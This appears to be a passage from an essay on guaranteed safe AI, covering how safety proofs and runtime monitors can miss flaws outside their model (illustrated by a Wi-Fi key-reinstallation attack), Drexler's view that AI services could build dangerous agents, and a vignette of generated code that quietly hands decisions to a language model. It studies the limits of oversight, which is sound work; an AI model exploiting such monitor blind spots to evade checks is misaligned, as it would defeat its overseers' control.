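A proof that a design is safe can replace checks that people neglect, but it holds only within its model of the world. Karnofsky quotes a comment by Wei Dai, who feared that somebody would prove an AI design safe using a wrong definition of "safe", as often happens in cryptography. Karnofsky thought this understated the danger. Even if the definition matched what the designers wanted, what they wanted might turn out to be terrible. Or the AI's picture of the world might contain a flaw that shows up only after the AI has changed its surroundings.

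Wi-Fi had a failure of the kind Dai described. In 2005, researchers proved that the messages a device exchanges to join a protected network keep the encryption key secret. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could trick a device into reinstalling a key it was already using, and so decrypt some of its traffic. The key stayed secret, as the proof said it would, but the proof hadn't covered when a device installs the key.

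Supporters of guaranteed safe AI can reply that people can at least criticize a written model, whereas nobody can examine the assumptions in an agent's weights. They can also have the system compare events with the model while it runs, and switch to something simpler and safer when the two don't match. That works for a power station with a safe way to shut down, as long as the sensors measure whatever has gone wrong. In the Wi-Fi case, a monitor that only checked whether the key was still secret would have detected nothing unusual.

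### When the design is an agent

People can also ask an AI system to design an agent. Drexler acknowledges that services able to build anything could build dangerous agents too, unless somebody prevents it. He expects the same services would by then be providing good advice and security against those agents, but this depends on the defenders using the services at least as well as the people building the agents.

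People can also end up with an agent without asking for one. Suppose the manager requests a program to handle suppliers' quotes and gets 40 lines of code, all of which she or a colleague can read. The first 39 lines fetch each quote, check the arithmetic and look up the supplier. The last line sends the quote to a language model and signs it if the model answers yes.

She has learned from reading the code where the decisions will happen, but not what they will be. She can send the code back and ask for a version that uses only written rules. That program will handle the ordinary quotes and pass her the odd ones, including the three-year offer.
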